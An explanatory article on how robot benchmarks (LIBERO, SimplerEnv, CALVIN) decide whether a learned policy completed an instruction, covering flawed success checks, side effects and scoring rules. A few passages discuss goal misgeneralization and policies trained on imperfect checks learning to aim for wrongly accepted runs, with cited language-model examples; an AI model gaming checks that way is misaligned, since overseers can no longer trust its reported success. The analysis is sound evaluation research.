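# Measuring whether generalist robots carried out the requested task

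## What a measurement of task completion has to tell apart

A generalist robot policy is a learned controller that can perform many tasks with one robot, and a written instruction determines which task it performs. Given an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate" and pictures from one or more cameras, the policy sends movement commands to the arm. Researchers used to train a separate policy for each robot, task and room, so nobody had to ask whether the robot had picked the right task. A generalist policy, however, can perform the wrong task well. Measuring task completion means finding out, over many attempts, whether the robot did what the instruction asked. The usual measure is the success rate, which is less informative than it looks.

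Many current generalist policies are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, trace the term to RT-2, a 2023 Google model. In the common recipe they describe, developers take a vision-language model trained on web images and text and train it further on robot recordings until it outputs movements alongside text or instead of it. Omitting time indices, they write such a policy as π(A | I, ℓ, q), where I is the camera images, ℓ is the instruction, q is the robot's readings of its own joints and gripper, and A is a short run of upcoming movements. The instruction is one of three inputs, and a trained network can fit this formula without using it.

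A rollout (also called an "episode" or "trial") is one attempt by a policy at one instruction from one starting scene. In simulation, code called a success check usually determines whether a rollout worked by reading the positions of objects. A typical example is *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), which Kadam and Parsa list as the most widely reported VLA benchmark. It expresses each task's goal as a function, built from relations such as On(A, B) and In(A, B), that returns 1 or 0 for any state of the scene. A physics engine supplies exact positions, but cameras only allow an estimate, as Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) point out in *No Free Checker*, their survey of such checks. With a physical robot, a person or a trained model therefore tends to judge whether the rollout worked.

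Each rollout is scored s = 1 if the check accepts it and s = 0 if the check rejects it, regardless of what else the cameras recorded. The success rate over N rollouts is the average of these scores, (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N, so 17 acceptances in 20 rollouts give 85%.

### One instruction, seven outcomes

A robot might be given the instruction "put the bowl on the plate" at a kitchen counter with a bowl, a plate and a mug on it, next to a cabinet with a drawer. This instruction is one of the ten tasks in LIBERO-Goal, one of LIBERO's task suites. *Commit While Futures Agree* (2026) lists all ten, which also include putting the bowl on the stove and putting it inside the top drawer.

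Here are seven ways the attempt could go, with the label each gets from a check that tests only whether the bowl is on the plate when the attempt ends.

| Outcome | Example | Label | Missing from the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Done as asked | The arm sets the bowl on the plate and lets go | Success | Nothing |
| Right object, not finished | The arm lifts the bowl and drops it beside the plate | Failure | The robot went for the right object |
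| Wrong object | The arm puts the mug on the plate | Failure | The robot went for the mug |
| Another task done well | The arm opens the drawer and puts the bowl inside | Failure | The robot completed a task, just not this one |
| Right end state, excluded route | The instruction adds "without passing over the mug", and the arm passes over the mug | Success | The route |
| Done, with a side effect | The bowl is on the plate, but the arm has knocked the mug over | Success | The mug |
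| Done, then undone | The arm sets the bowl on the plate, then sweeps it off again | Failure | The bowl was on the plate for a while |

The check only detects whether the bowl is on the plate, so it sorts the seven outcomes into two groups.

Failures need to be told apart because a robot that drops the bowl needs a different fix from one that puts it neatly in a drawer when asked to put it somewhere else. Some newer benchmarks therefore record the robot's choice of object separately from the result. *ManipScope* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) records which candidate object the robot first moves by at least 5 cm. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) uses a "grounding rate", the share of rollouts in which the gripper touches the object named in the instruction, even if the robot does not finish the task. Either measure would distinguish dropping the bowl from moving a mug instead, but neither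 would detect that the bowl was put in the wrong place, because the robot still chose the right object.

No check of the final state alone can detect whether the robot reached the goal by a prohibited method. *LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026) specifies each task by its initial conditions, its goal and its "process constraints", meaning the actions and tools the robot may use and the harm it must avoid along the way. In its jelly-handling task, the robot must lift, return and release the jelly without damaging it at any point. Some instructions concern only the process. If someone asks a robot to shake a bottle, the bottle's final position doesn't show whether the robot shook it.

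Published rules differ on how to score the bowl that went onto the plate and came off again. *SOLE-R1* (2026) counts a rollout as successful if the goal condition holds at any timestep, and explicitly includes brief successes. *F4R* (2026) requires the condition to hold at the end of the episode and to stay stable after the robot lets go. The same rollout scores 1 under the first rule and 0 under the second, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which rule was used. The question doesn't arise in LIBERO, because its simulation stops as soon as all the goal relations are true, before the arm can undo its work. Human judgments also differ on this point. When Navasardyan, Danielyan and colleagues (2026) compared their own labels with those of human evaluators in *RoboGrade*, some of the disagreements arose because evaluators could credit a lift even though the robot then dropped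 the object.

A definition of task completion can close most of the gaps. For pick-and-place tasks, *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* (2026) proposes one that requires the correct object to rest inside the intended container, after release, for a set observation interval, within a deadline, and with no "disqualifying event". In the counter example, this definition would reject the bowl that came off again. It would also reject the forbidden route and the spilled mug, but only if someone had listed them as disqualifying events beforehand.

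### Phantom success and silent failure

*Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) names the two ways a success check can be wrong. A phantom success is a rollout that the check accepts although it does not satisfy the instruction. The robot may have done only part of the task, done something else, or merely passed through a state that the code accepts. A silent failure is a rollout that the check rejects although it satisfies the instruction, because the robot took a route or reached an end state that the wording allows but the code does not. Both definitions compare the check with the judgment of a person who reads the instruction and looks at the scene.

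Both kinds of error can easily arise when a robot is asked to put a bowl on a plate. If the code tests only whether the bowl is within 3 cm of the plate horizontally, it will accept a bowl that the gripper is still holding above the plate, which is a phantom success. If the code instead requires the bowl to be within 1 cm of the plate's centre, it will reject a bowl sitting safely nearer the rim, although anyone watching would say the task was done. Song and colleagues confirmed 61 defects of these two kinds in three simulated benchmarks.

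In the table, the forbidden route is a phantom success but the spilled mug is not. The instruction asked for a bowl on a plate, and the check correctly reported that the bowl was there. No check covered the mug, and improving the bowl check would not detect the spill, so side effects need a separate measurement. The person cannot settle some cases either. An upside-down bowl is on the plate in one valid sense, but two reasonable judges could disagree about whether it counts.

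The two errors can hide each other. Let p be the true share of successful rollouts, a the share of true failures that the check wrongly accepts, and b the share of true successes that it wrongly rejects. The reported rate is then

p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a.

With p = 60%, a = 15% and b = 10%, this comes to 54% + 6% = 60%. The reported rate equals the true rate, even though 12 in every 100 labels are wrong.

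False acceptances inflate the measured success rate most when a policy is weak. *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* sets strict targets for a judge of rollouts: it should accept at most 2% of failures and at least 90% of successes. If a judge that just meets both targets evaluates a policy that succeeds 5% of the time, the measured success rate will be 4.5% + 1.9% = 6.4%, and nearly a third of the recorded successes will actually be failures. Correcting a published result for these errors requires knowing how often the judge accepts successes and failures, and those rates are usually unavailable. Wan and colleagues observe that benchmarks routinely report the policy's success rate but report the error rate of the check far less often.

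### Three questions in one number

Even if every success is checked perfectly, a single success rate doesn't separate whether the robot can do the task, whether it chose the task because of the instruction, and whether it left everything else alone.

A success is decent evidence that a robot can do a task, but a failure can come from poor physical skill or from misunderstanding the instruction. Suppose two policies both score 50% when asked to pick up the bowl. One always reaches for the bowl but drops it half the time. The other grips perfectly but chooses between the bowl and the mug at random. The score doesn't show that the first needs to improve at grasping and the second at connecting words to objects. To separate these problems, *RoboFollow* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) splits each task into stages and scores each stage twice, once for attempting the right thing (intent) and once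 for physically achieving it (execution). It also reserves 20% of the score for a finishing stage, in which the robot has to refrain from unrelated actions once the task is complete, so an arm that swept the bowl off again would at least lose points.

A single rollout cannot show whether the instruction caused the robot's behaviour. Testing this requires keeping the scene fixed, changing the request and seeing whether the behaviour changes with it. Guo and colleagues argue that if a scene allows only one sensible task, the language becomes redundant and a policy can score highly while barely using it. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) report this kind of failure in *Encoded but Not in Control*. When they asked for a different visible object in a familiar scene, the policies they tested mostly went for the old one.

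When a generalist policy puts a bowl on a plate, the reason it did so matters, because the next instruction will be different. For a robot at a fixed workstation whose one job never changes, it would be hard to argue that the reason matters as long as the bowl ends up on the plate.

A robot can complete the requested task and still disturb other things around it. In the roughly 2,300 real-robot recordings that Navasardyan and colleagues assembled, 38.9% of the successes involved some harm, a repeated attempt at a step, or both. Some benchmarks now count such problems separately. *RoboPRO* (2026), for example, reports a collision rate beside its success rate.

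### Why a high score can hide a different goal

Goal specification is the problem of getting a machine to pursue the goal its users mean. Suppose every training recording from this kitchen shows the bowl going onto the plate. A policy trained on these recordings could learn to follow the instruction, or it could learn to put the bowl on the plate whenever it sees both. If the tests only repeat the familiar request, both policies make the same movements and earn the same score, even over another thousand rollouts. A test that asks for the mug instead would show which of the two the policy had learned.

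*ManipScope* lists this among the ways a policy can succeed without following language, since the policy has a fixed preference that coincides with the only rule the scene tests. The wider machine learning literature calls this pattern goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) defines it as a case where a system in a new setting has the abilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour fits some other goal instead. The definition concerns only behaviour, so it applies to a robot arm without any claim that the arm wants something.

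*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a game-playing agent that could still get through the levels but did not pursue its goal of collecting the coins. It argues that such failures may be more dangerous than a loss of skill, because a capable agent can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states. In the kitchen, a skilled arm that pursues the wrong task will complete it, whereas a clumsy one would leave the bowl roughly where it was.

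A high-scoring policy may still have the abilities the benchmark is meant to test. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares the situation to a written driving test that a candidate could pass by memorising the answer key. Passing such a test is no evidence that someone can drive, although many people who pass drive well. Jiang, Tan and colleagues built a small model with no language encoder that comes close to the best published LIBERO scores. This proves that LIBERO has a similar shortcut, but not that any other policy used it.

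Researchers now also use success checks as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a policy learns by trial and error to produce whatever the check accepts. If the check accepts a run that did not complete the task (a phantom success), training reinforces the behaviour that produced it. Wan and colleagues warn that a policy trained this way learns to aim for such runs. The demonstrations they cite come from language models working on reasoning problems, not from robots.

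## How LIBERO and SimplerEnv decide that a task is done

Researchers often report results for generalist policies on two simulated benchmarks, LIBERO and SimplerEnv. Their success checks use only the simulator's record of the scene, not the camera images or the wording of the instruction. The task's designers decided beforehand which arrangement of objects the instruction asks for, and the code tests for that arrangement.

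### LIBERO's suites and goal files

Liu and colleagues built LIBERO to study lifelong learning, in which a robot learns tasks one after another and should not lose the earlier ones. Most papers on VLAs now use it as an ordinary test of success. They report four suites of ten tasks each:

- LIBERO-Spatial always asks for a bowl on a plate. The scene contains two identical bowls, and the instruction picks one out by its location, such as "next to the ramekin".
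- LIBERO-Object asks for a different grocery item in the basket each time.
- LIBERO-Goal keeps the same objects in the same places and changes the request, for example from "turn on the stove" to "put the bowl on the plate".
- LIBERO-Long has tasks with several parts, such as putting a mug in the microwave and closing it.

Another 90 short tasks complete the benchmark, and Liu and colleagues used those for pretraining.

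Each task has a file that sets out the scene, the instruction and the goal in a version of PDDL, a language from research on automated planning. The goal is a list of conditions called predicates, which can concern a single object, as Open(X) and TurnOff(X) do, as well as relations such as On(A, B). All the predicates on a task's list have to be true at once. If each predicate p is 1 when true and 0 when false, the goal function for a scene x is the product

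g(x) = p₁(x) × p₂(x) × … × p_k(x).

"Put the bowl on the plate" has only one predicate, On(bowl, plate). The function takes the state at a single moment as its input, so it cannot express "first", "gently" or "without passing over the mug".

### From coordinates to "on" and "in"

The simulator stores coordinates, joint positions and a list of which bodies are touching, but not whether one object is "on" another. The documentation of RoboVerse, a project that rebuilt LIBERO to run in its own software, explains how LIBERO's code works this out from the stored data.

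In LIBERO's code, one object is on another if it is higher, the two are touching, and their centres are within 3 cm of each other when seen from above. An object is on a marked region of a larger fixture, such as the cooking area of the stove, if it is within the region and touching the fixture. For a marked region of the table, being within the region is enough.

"In" checks whether the object's position falls within an invisible box that marks the inside of the container. The code extends this box 1 cm downwards so that an object resting on the floor of a drawer doesn't narrowly fail. The position is a single point, so a long object could stick out of the drawer and still count as in it.

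Whether an object counts as open, closed, on or off depends on how far its joint has moved, and each type of object has its own thresholds. A drawer that is ajar can fall between the thresholds for open and closed, in which case it would fail both "open the drawer" and "close the drawer".

None of these tests involves the gripper, so a bowl passes once the arm presses it onto the plate, even if the robot never lets go. A bowl held above the plate fails because it isn't touching the plate.

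### One task from file to verdict

Liu and colleagues print the whole file for one kitchen task, "open the top drawer of the cabinet and put the bowl in it". The file places the bowl at a random point in a 5 cm square in the middle of the table, with a plate about 25 cm to one side and a cabinet about 30 cm to the other. The goal has two predicates, Open(top drawer) and In(bowl, top drawer), which the code evaluates after every command the policy sends.

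| Moment in the rollout | Open | In | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The drawer is ajar, short of the "open" threshold | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The drawer is open | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The gripper holds the bowl above the drawer | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The bowl enters the box that marks the drawer's inside | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At the last row, the simulation stops and the rollout counts as a success. If the arm had bumped the drawer nearly shut while lowering the bowl, Open would have gone back to 0, and the robot would have had to pull the drawer out again to succeed. The plate isn't part of the goal, so the rollout would count as a success even if the robot had pushed the plate onto the floor.

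If g never reaches 1, the rollout runs to a step limit and counts as a failure. Liu and colleagues allowed 600 steps, which is 30 seconds of simulated time at LIBERO's usual 20 commands per second. Later evaluation scripts often set shorter limits for each suite.

### Stopping at the first success

Under this rule the score of a rollout with a limit of H steps is

s = max(g(x₁), g(x₂), …, g(x_H)),

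where x₁, x₂ and so on are the successive scenes. A check of the final scene would give g(x_H) instead, which can never be larger. For a policy that always puts the bowl on the plate and then sweeps it off, that is the difference between 100% and 0%.

Taking the maximum also gives credit for retries, so the score depends on the step limit. Suppose a policy has a 50% chance of placing the bowl correctly on each independent attempt. It scores 50% if the limit allows one attempt and 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, if it allows three. Two papers that use the same tasks but different step limits therefore measure slightly different things.

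Stopping early makes practical sense because many policies cannot signal that they have finished, and the recordings they learned from usually end soon after the task does. If left running, such a policy would move the arm in a situation it wasn't trained for, and a check of the final scene would penalise it for that. But LIBERO's score doesn't measure what the robot does after the bowl is on the plate, which matters for a household robot.

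The same signal can also be used for training. *Discover, Learn, and Reinforce* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) trained small policies on LIBERO tasks by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 on the last step of a successful rollout and 0 everywhere else. Later rewards were discounted, so a quick success was worth more than a slow one. The reward is no higher for a route that avoids the plate, and if the shortest route runs through it, the discounted reward is higher for knocking it over.

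### LIBERO's score

The common protocol for VLAs runs each task 50 times, which makes 500 rollouts per suite and 2,000 in total. With S for the number of successes in a suite, the headline score is the plain average of the four suites:

LIBERO score = ¼ × (S_Spatial + S_Object + S_Goal + S_Long) / 500.

The outcome of one rollout therefore changes its suite's score by 0.2 percentage points and the average by 0.05. But the number of rollouts varies. Liu and colleagues originally used 20 per task, and Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation*, which many newcomers will follow, recommends running 10 per task and averaging over three random seeds.

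The best LIBERO scores are now close to 100%. *What Should Robot Policies Learn to Predict?* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists averages from 76.5% for OpenVLA, an older open model, to 98.15% for the best of the paper's own policies. Within each suite, the scores of the paper's own policies are all multiples of 0.2 points, which is what 500 rollouts per suite would produce. If so, the best policy failed 37 times in 2,000 attempts, and 24 of those failures were in LIBERO-Long. The older policies' scores also differ most on that suite, where several conditions have to hold at once. OpenVLA gets 88.4% on LIBERO-Object but 53.7% on LIBERO-Long.

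### SimplerEnv's conditions

*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimplerEnv to estimate how policies trained on recordings of real robots would perform on those robots, without using the robots. SimplerEnv simulates the Google Robot, a mobile robot with one arm, and the WidowX, a small tabletop arm. It has 25 tasks by RoboVerse's count, 21 for the Google Robot and four for the WidowX.

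There is no shared goal language like LIBERO's. Each family of tasks has its own condition in the released code.

| Instruction | Condition for success |
|---|---|
| "pick coke can" | The gripper holds the can, and the can touches nothing except the robot |
| "move A near B" | A has moved more than 3 cm and farther than any other object; the gap between A and B is at most about 10 cm; B is the object nearest to A, give or take 1 cm |
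| "open" or "close" a named drawer | That drawer is at least 15 cm out, or at most 5 cm out |
| WidowX placements, such as "put carrot on plate" | The carrot is over the plate, at about the height where it would rest, and touches nothing except the plate and the robot |

In SimplerEnv, the can only has to be lifted off the table. The placement rule is looser for two of the four WidowX tasks. A spoon may hang over the edge of its towel, and an eggplant may sit at a wider range of heights in its basket. As in LIBERO, a carrot on the plate passes even if it is still between the robot's fingers, because the code explicitly ignores contact with the robot.

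"Move near" is the only one of these conditions that compares the requested object with the others. Li and colleagues put three objects on the table: one to move, one to move it towards, and a distractor. The rollout fails if the robot moves the distractor instead of the requested object, or if it moves both but pushes the distractor farther. Pushing the distractor a shorter distance than the requested object does not cause a failure.

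The drawer condition, at the other extreme, depends only on the position of one drawer. A robot that opened all three drawers when asked for the middle one would pass. The thresholds are a matter of choice. LoongForge's *GR00T-N1.6 SimplerEnv Guide*, a set of instructions for testing an Nvidia policy, describes a version with WidowX drawer tasks where 10 cm counts as open and 4 cm as closed. Its environment has a default limit of 120 steps, but the official test program raises it to 300.

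For the WidowX tasks, SimplerEnv also reports the share of rollouts in which the robot grasped the right object. This intermediate score, which does not count toward the success rate, distinguishes a policy that cannot pick up the carrot from one that picks it up but misses the plate.

The protocol for real robots has 75 trials for "pick coke can" (25 positions with the can in three orientations), 60 for "move near", 54 for opening and closing drawers, and 24 for each WidowX task. With 24 trials, a single outcome changes the success rate by more than 4 percentage points. The simulated version repeats these trials with different arm colours for the Google Robot, and with several random seeds for policies whose outputs involve chance.

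SimplerEnv's main evaluation script runs until the policy signals that it has finished or the steps run out, and it records whether the task is successful at the last step. The short example loop in the project's documentation instead stops at the first success, so anyone who builds on it gets LIBERO's rule. Stopping at the first success can exclude most of a rollout from the score. In one of RoboVerse's recordings, an older Google policy called RT-1 met the coke can condition after 10 commands, or about three seconds at the Google Robot's rate of three per second. A first-success rule would count that rollout as a success whatever the robot did next.

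### The seven outcomes under both checks

The table below applies both checks to the seven outcomes for "put the bowl on the plate". SimplerEnv's nearest task is "put carrot on plate", with the carrot standing in for the bowl. Its scene has only a carrot and a plate, so the comparison assumes an added mug and cabinet.

| Outcome | LIBERO | SimplerEnv |
|---|---|---|
| Done as asked | Pass | Pass |
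| Right object, dropped beside the plate | Fail | Fail, with credit for the grasp |
| Mug on the plate instead | Fail | Fail |
| Right object, put neatly in the drawer | Fail | Fail, with credit for the grasp |
| Done, by a route the instruction excluded | Pass | Pass |
| Done, with the mug knocked over | Pass | Pass |
| Done, then undone | Pass | Fail with the main script, pass if the loop stops at the first success |

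LIBERO and SimplerEnv both count it as a failure when the robot moves the wrong object instead of the right one, and LIBERO does so even when the two look identical. In LIBERO-Spatial, the goal specifies one of two bowls by an internal label, so putting the other bowl on the plate fails the task. SimplerEnv's grasp score gives the same credit whether the robot then drops the carrot or puts it in a drawer, although only the second looks like a misunderstanding.

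No list of predicates could catch the excluded route, but one could catch a displaced mug, because the code has access to the mug's final position and the goal just doesn't mention it. Adding a predicate to a LIBERO goal that requires the mug to be within its starting region would catch a mug that the robot pushed away, though perhaps not one that fell over on the spot. It is harder to decide which other objects to list. A kitchen scene has many objects, some tasks can't be done without nudging a few of them, and a rule that nothing else may move would fail many rollouts that any owner of the kitchen would accept. Leaving out all these objects, including the mug, avoids such false alarms, but then a policy that completes the task and knocks over the mug every time gets the same 100% as a careful one.

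SimplerEnv's contact rule detects a few of these accidents by chance. If the falling mug comes to rest against the carrot, the rollout fails because the carrot is touching something other than the plate and the robot, but the rollout passes if the mug rolls off the table and smashes.

### Why researchers use them anyway

These checks are crude, but the alternative is usually to have a person score a real robot and reset it after every attempt. Li and colleagues report that SimplerEnv, running on one consumer graphics card, is about seven times faster than a real evaluation, and it carries no risk of damaging hardware. In their real-robot tests, the operators stopped the drawer tasks for one barely trained policy after two trials because it might have damaged the robot.

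The verdicts are also repeatable. LIBERO comes with stored starting scenes, so two policies can be tested on identical ones. RoboVerse's rewritten version of LIBERO's check always agreed with the original on replayed demonstrations from all 130 tasks. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026, *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*) can replay a recorded LIBERO rollout so that every bit of the simulation matches. Outsiders can check published scores too, as *DeepInsight II* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) did by rerunning released policies on LIBERO and SimplerEnv with each benchmark's own success condition.

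Code applies the same 3 cm threshold to every policy, whereas human judges get tired, may know whose policy they are watching, and disagree about whether a brief lift deserves credit. Anyone who thinks 3 cm is the wrong number can find it in the code and dispute it, which is harder to do with someone's impression of a video.

A repeatable verdict can still be wrong. A success condition that accepts a bowl still in the gripper will accept it in all 2,000 rollouts, and running more rollouts only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong success rate. The simulated physics can also cause errors. Zhou and colleagues found rollouts in another benchmark, RoboTwin, where the policy put a can in a basket and the simulator flung it out again.

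These scoring mistakes may not matter much when comparing two versions of the same policy, because both versions probably benefit from the same ones. Comparing policies that behave differently is riskier. If one policy releases the bowl and withdraws while the other keeps pressing it against the plate, LIBERO counts both as successes, even though only the first has finished the task.

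## Scoring chains of instructions in CALVIN

In LIBERO and SimplerEnv, each instruction starts from a scene that the designers prepared, but a robot in a real kitchen starts from whatever its last job left behind. *CALVIN* (Mees, Hermann and colleagues, 2021) is a simulated benchmark that tests whether robots can handle this. The robot gets up to five instructions in a row, the scene is not reset between them, and the first failure ends the attempt. The main score, average completed length, is the mean number of instructions completed per attempt and ranges from 0 to 5.

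### The desk and the chains

CALVIN simulates a Franka Panda arm at a desk. The desk has a drawer, a cabinet with a sliding door, a button for a green LED, a switch for a light bulb, and red, blue and pink blocks. Mees and colleagues defined 34 tasks, such as opening the drawer or pushing the blue block to the left. The desk comes in four versions, called environments A, B, C and D, which have different textures and put the door, drawer, button and switch in different places.

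To collect the training data, three untrained people steered the arm with a virtual-reality headset for about six hours in each environment. Their only instruction was to explore without dropping objects off the table. Code then searched the recordings for short clips of any of the 34 tasks and attached written instructions to about 1% of the data. The test instructions use wordings that do not occur in training.

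Labels such as D→D and ABC→D on CALVIN results give the training environments, then the test environment. In ABC→D, the most common version, the training data excludes the test desk but includes a drawer, a door and other fixtures in different positions. ABCD→D is easier to interpret as a test of skill than of generalisation, because its training data includes the test desk.

Mees and colleagues made the chains by generating sequences of five tasks and removing those that were impossible, circular or repetitive, which left 1,000. In one chain, the robot has to open the drawer, push a block into it, take the block out, stack it on another block and close the drawer. The arm returns to a neutral pose before each chain, but not between tasks within a chain. Mees and colleagues explain in the project's documentation that the arm's starting position could otherwise bias the policy.

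The robot has 360 steps for each instruction, which is 12 seconds at CALVIN's rate of 30 commands per second. The labelled training clips came from windows of 64 frames, or about two seconds, so the limit leaves time for a detour or several tries. Once the check passes, the robot gets the next instruction. If the steps run out first, the chain ends and the robot never receives the remaining instructions.

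### Comparing the scene with how it was

Unlike LIBERO's check, which uses a single scene, CALVIN's check compares the scene when the current instruction began with the scene now. It passes if the difference between them meets the task's condition.

| Task | Required difference between the two scenes |
|---|---|
| Push a block left or right | The named block has moved more than 10 cm that way and touches a surface in both scenes |
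| Rotate a block left or right | The named block has turned more than 60° that way and tipped no more than 30° |
| Open or close the drawer | The drawer has moved at least 10 cm out or in |
| Lift a block from the table | The gripper, which was not touching the block at the start, has raised it at least 5 cm |
| Place a block in the drawer | The gripper was holding the block at the start, and the block is now in the drawer |
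| Stack blocks | A block is on top of another, and the gripper is not touching it |

This lets CALVIN use instructions that LIBERO's goal files cannot express. Checking whether a block has moved to the left, for example, requires comparing the desk before and after. The comparison does not show how the block moved, so a robot that picked it up, carried it 15 cm to the left and set it down would pass a "push" instruction. That would be a phantom success if the person who gave the instruction cared about pushing.

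The comparison can also cause silent failures. If the arm accidentally pulls the drawer most of the way out during one task and the next instruction is to open it, the robot may open it fully and still fail because the drawer had less than 10 cm left to travel. A light that is already on when the instruction arrives cannot count as turned on.

Each of CALVIN's checks ignores everything outside its own success condition. In the released code, the push and rotation checks read only the named block's position. The drawer check will still pass if a robot asked to open the drawer also switches off the bulb and sweeps the red block onto the floor.

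The same code could detect some of this behaviour. One of its functions compares two scenes and returns all of the 34 tasks that the change between them satisfies. Mees and colleagues used this kind of detection to label their training clips, but the evaluation checks only for the requested task. Checking for all 34 after a failure would distinguish a robot that did nothing from one that pushed the red block when asked to push the blue one. Mees and colleagues saw their baseline policy make this mistake. The check would not detect a block on the floor, because none of the 34 tasks puts one there.

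Comparisons with the earliest results need some care because the test conditions have changed. According to the changelog kept by Mees and colleagues, an update in January 2022 changed the starting states, and one in February changed the criteria for pushing and lifting and slightly altered the mix of tasks in the chains.

### From chains to a score

Let c₁, c₂ and so on up to c_N be the number of instructions completed in each of N chains. The cumulative rate at k is the share of chains in which the robot completed at least the first k instructions:

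R_k = (number of chains with c_i ≥ k) / N.

The average completed length is

L = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / N = R₁ + R₂ + R₃ + R₄ + R₅.

The two expressions are equal because a chain with three completed instructions counts once in each of R₁, R₂ and R₃. Mees and colleagues originally tabulated only the five cumulative rates. Later papers, including *Diffusion Trajectory-guided Policy for Long-horizon Robot Manipulation* (2025), add a last column for the average length, which has become the number people compare.

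The cumulative rate R_k includes every failure up to and including the k-th instruction, so it can't show how hard that instruction was for the robots that reached it. The conditional rate, R_k / R_{k−1} with R₀ = 1, measures this. For example, an invented policy with cumulative rates of 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50 percent has conditional rates of about 90, 89, 88, 86 and 83 percent.

| Instruction | Chains that reach it | Chains that complete it | Cumulative rate | Conditional rate |
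|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 900 | 800 | 80% | 89% |
| 3 | 800 | 700 | 70% | 88% |
| 4 | 700 | 600 | 60% | 86% |
| 5 | 600 | 500 | 50% | 83% |

The average length is 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 3.5. The policy attempted 4,000 of the 5,000 instructions and completed 3,500, so its success rate on the instructions it attempted was 87.5%. Dividing 3.5 by 5 gives only 70% because it counts the 1,000 instructions the policy was never given as failures.

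If every instruction succeeded independently with the same probability p, the average length would be p + p² + p³ + p⁴ + p⁵. With p = 90%, this gives 3.69. An average length of 4.80 implies that p is about 98.6%. The same gain in p adds more to the average length when p is high. Going from 70% to 71% adds about 0.07, while going from 98% to 99% adds 0.14.

In their audit of robot benchmarks, Jiang, Tan and colleagues list the best average lengths as 4.80 on ABCD→D and 4.78 on ABC→D, excluding policies fine-tuned by reinforcement learning. The best ABC→D baseline in the original paper completed the first instruction in 30.4% of chains and the first two in 1.3%, for an average length of about 0.32.

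### What the later instructions test

After the first instruction, the policy starts each task with the scene as the previous task left it. The blocks may be in odd places, and the arm may be at the wrong end of the desk or still holding something. A benchmark that resets after every task cannot detect when a robot completes one task in a way that makes the next one harder.

When Mees and colleagues trained and tested their baseline in environment D, it completed the first instruction in 48.9% of chains but the first two in only 12.9%. It therefore completed the second instruction in about 26% of the chains where it had completed the first, roughly half its success rate on the first instruction. The arm's starting position may explain more of this drop than moved objects do, because the baseline's performance depended heavily on where the arm started, and only the first instruction starts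 from the neutral pose.

Much stronger policies show a milder version of the same decline. The model page *SLIM for CALVIN* reports cumulative success rates of 99.3, 96.7, 92.3, 87.1 and 80.2 percent for a compact policy on ABC→D, which add up to an average length of 4.556. The policy's success rate on the instructions it reaches falls from about 99.3% for the first to 92.1% for the fifth.

Some of that gap probably comes from the tasks themselves. The mix of tasks differs between the first position and the fifth, partly because the gripper starts empty, so a chain cannot begin with placing a held block in the drawer. There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because chains that contain a task the policy can't do tend to end early, and those that reach the fifth instruction are therefore easier than average. Measuring the effect of the mess alone would require giving the policy the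 same instructions again on a tidy desk.

### What the average hides

When a policy fails an instruction, it isn't tested on the rest of the chain. The 2021 baseline had an average length of 0.65 in environment D, so it never received about two-thirds of the 5,000 instructions. Those instructions count the same as failed attempts in the score, although nobody knows how the robot would have done on them.

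A policy's score also depends on where in the chain its weak task falls. Suppose a policy does everything perfectly except turn on the light bulb. It scores 0 on a chain that starts with the bulb and 4 on a chain that ends with it. CALVIN's evaluation program also prints a success rate for each task, counting only the times the policy attempted it, which would make the problem with the bulb obvious. But papers often report only the average length and the cumulative rates.

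Quite different robots can have the same average length. A robot that completes half of its chains and fails the first instruction of the rest averages 2.5 instructions per chain. A robot that succeeds at each instruction independently about 78% of the time has the same average but completes only 28% of its chains. In a less extreme case, Shen and colleagues list π₀, a well-known VLA, as completing all five instructions in 60.1% of chains, with an average length of 3.840. One of their own policies, trained on half the usual budget, completed fewer full chains (57.7%) but had a higher average length (3.971). Which policy is better depends on whether a partly completed chain is useful to the user.

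Within a single instruction there is no credit for getting partway. Pulling the drawer out by 8 cm earns the same as ignoring it.

Unrequested actions lower the score only if they interfere with a later instruction. In the chain with the drawer and the block, a robot that opens the drawer and bumps it shut again will probably fail, because the block has to go in next. If it switches on the bulb instead, the score stays at 5, because no later instruction in that chain involves the bulb. In a chain that later asks for the bulb to be turned on, the same accident would make the robot fail. Anything the robot breaks during the fifth instruction leaves the score unchanged, because no instruction follows. The penalty for an accident therefore depends on which tasks come later, which has little to do with how much an owner would mind it.

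Scoring chains of instructions gives CALVIN some ability to detect side effects, more than LIBERO has. But the average length records only where the chain stopped, so a failure at the fourth instruction could mean either that the robot lacked the skill or that it had wrecked the scene at the second.

### Moving the blocks and redrawing the chains

CALVIN's training recordings contain blocks in many positions on the table, but the official test in environment D always starts them in the same positions. Jiang, Tan and colleagues tested whether scores depended on this fixed setup by drawing new starting positions and orientations for the blocks from the training range and keeping everything else the same, including the 1,000 instruction chains. On ABC→D, they tested X-VLA, a fairly recent VLA with 0.9 billion parameters, and two older policies, GR-1 and RoboFlamingo.

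In a separate experiment, the researchers used CALVIN's own generator to make two new lists of 1,000 chains and ran the same policies on both. The table gives the average lengths, with their own rerun of the official test as the baseline.

| Policy | Official test | New block positions | New instruction chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 4.17 | 3.14 | 4.18 |
| GR-1 | 3.24 | 2.50 | 3.14 |
| RoboFlamingo | 2.37 | 1.87 | 2.30 |

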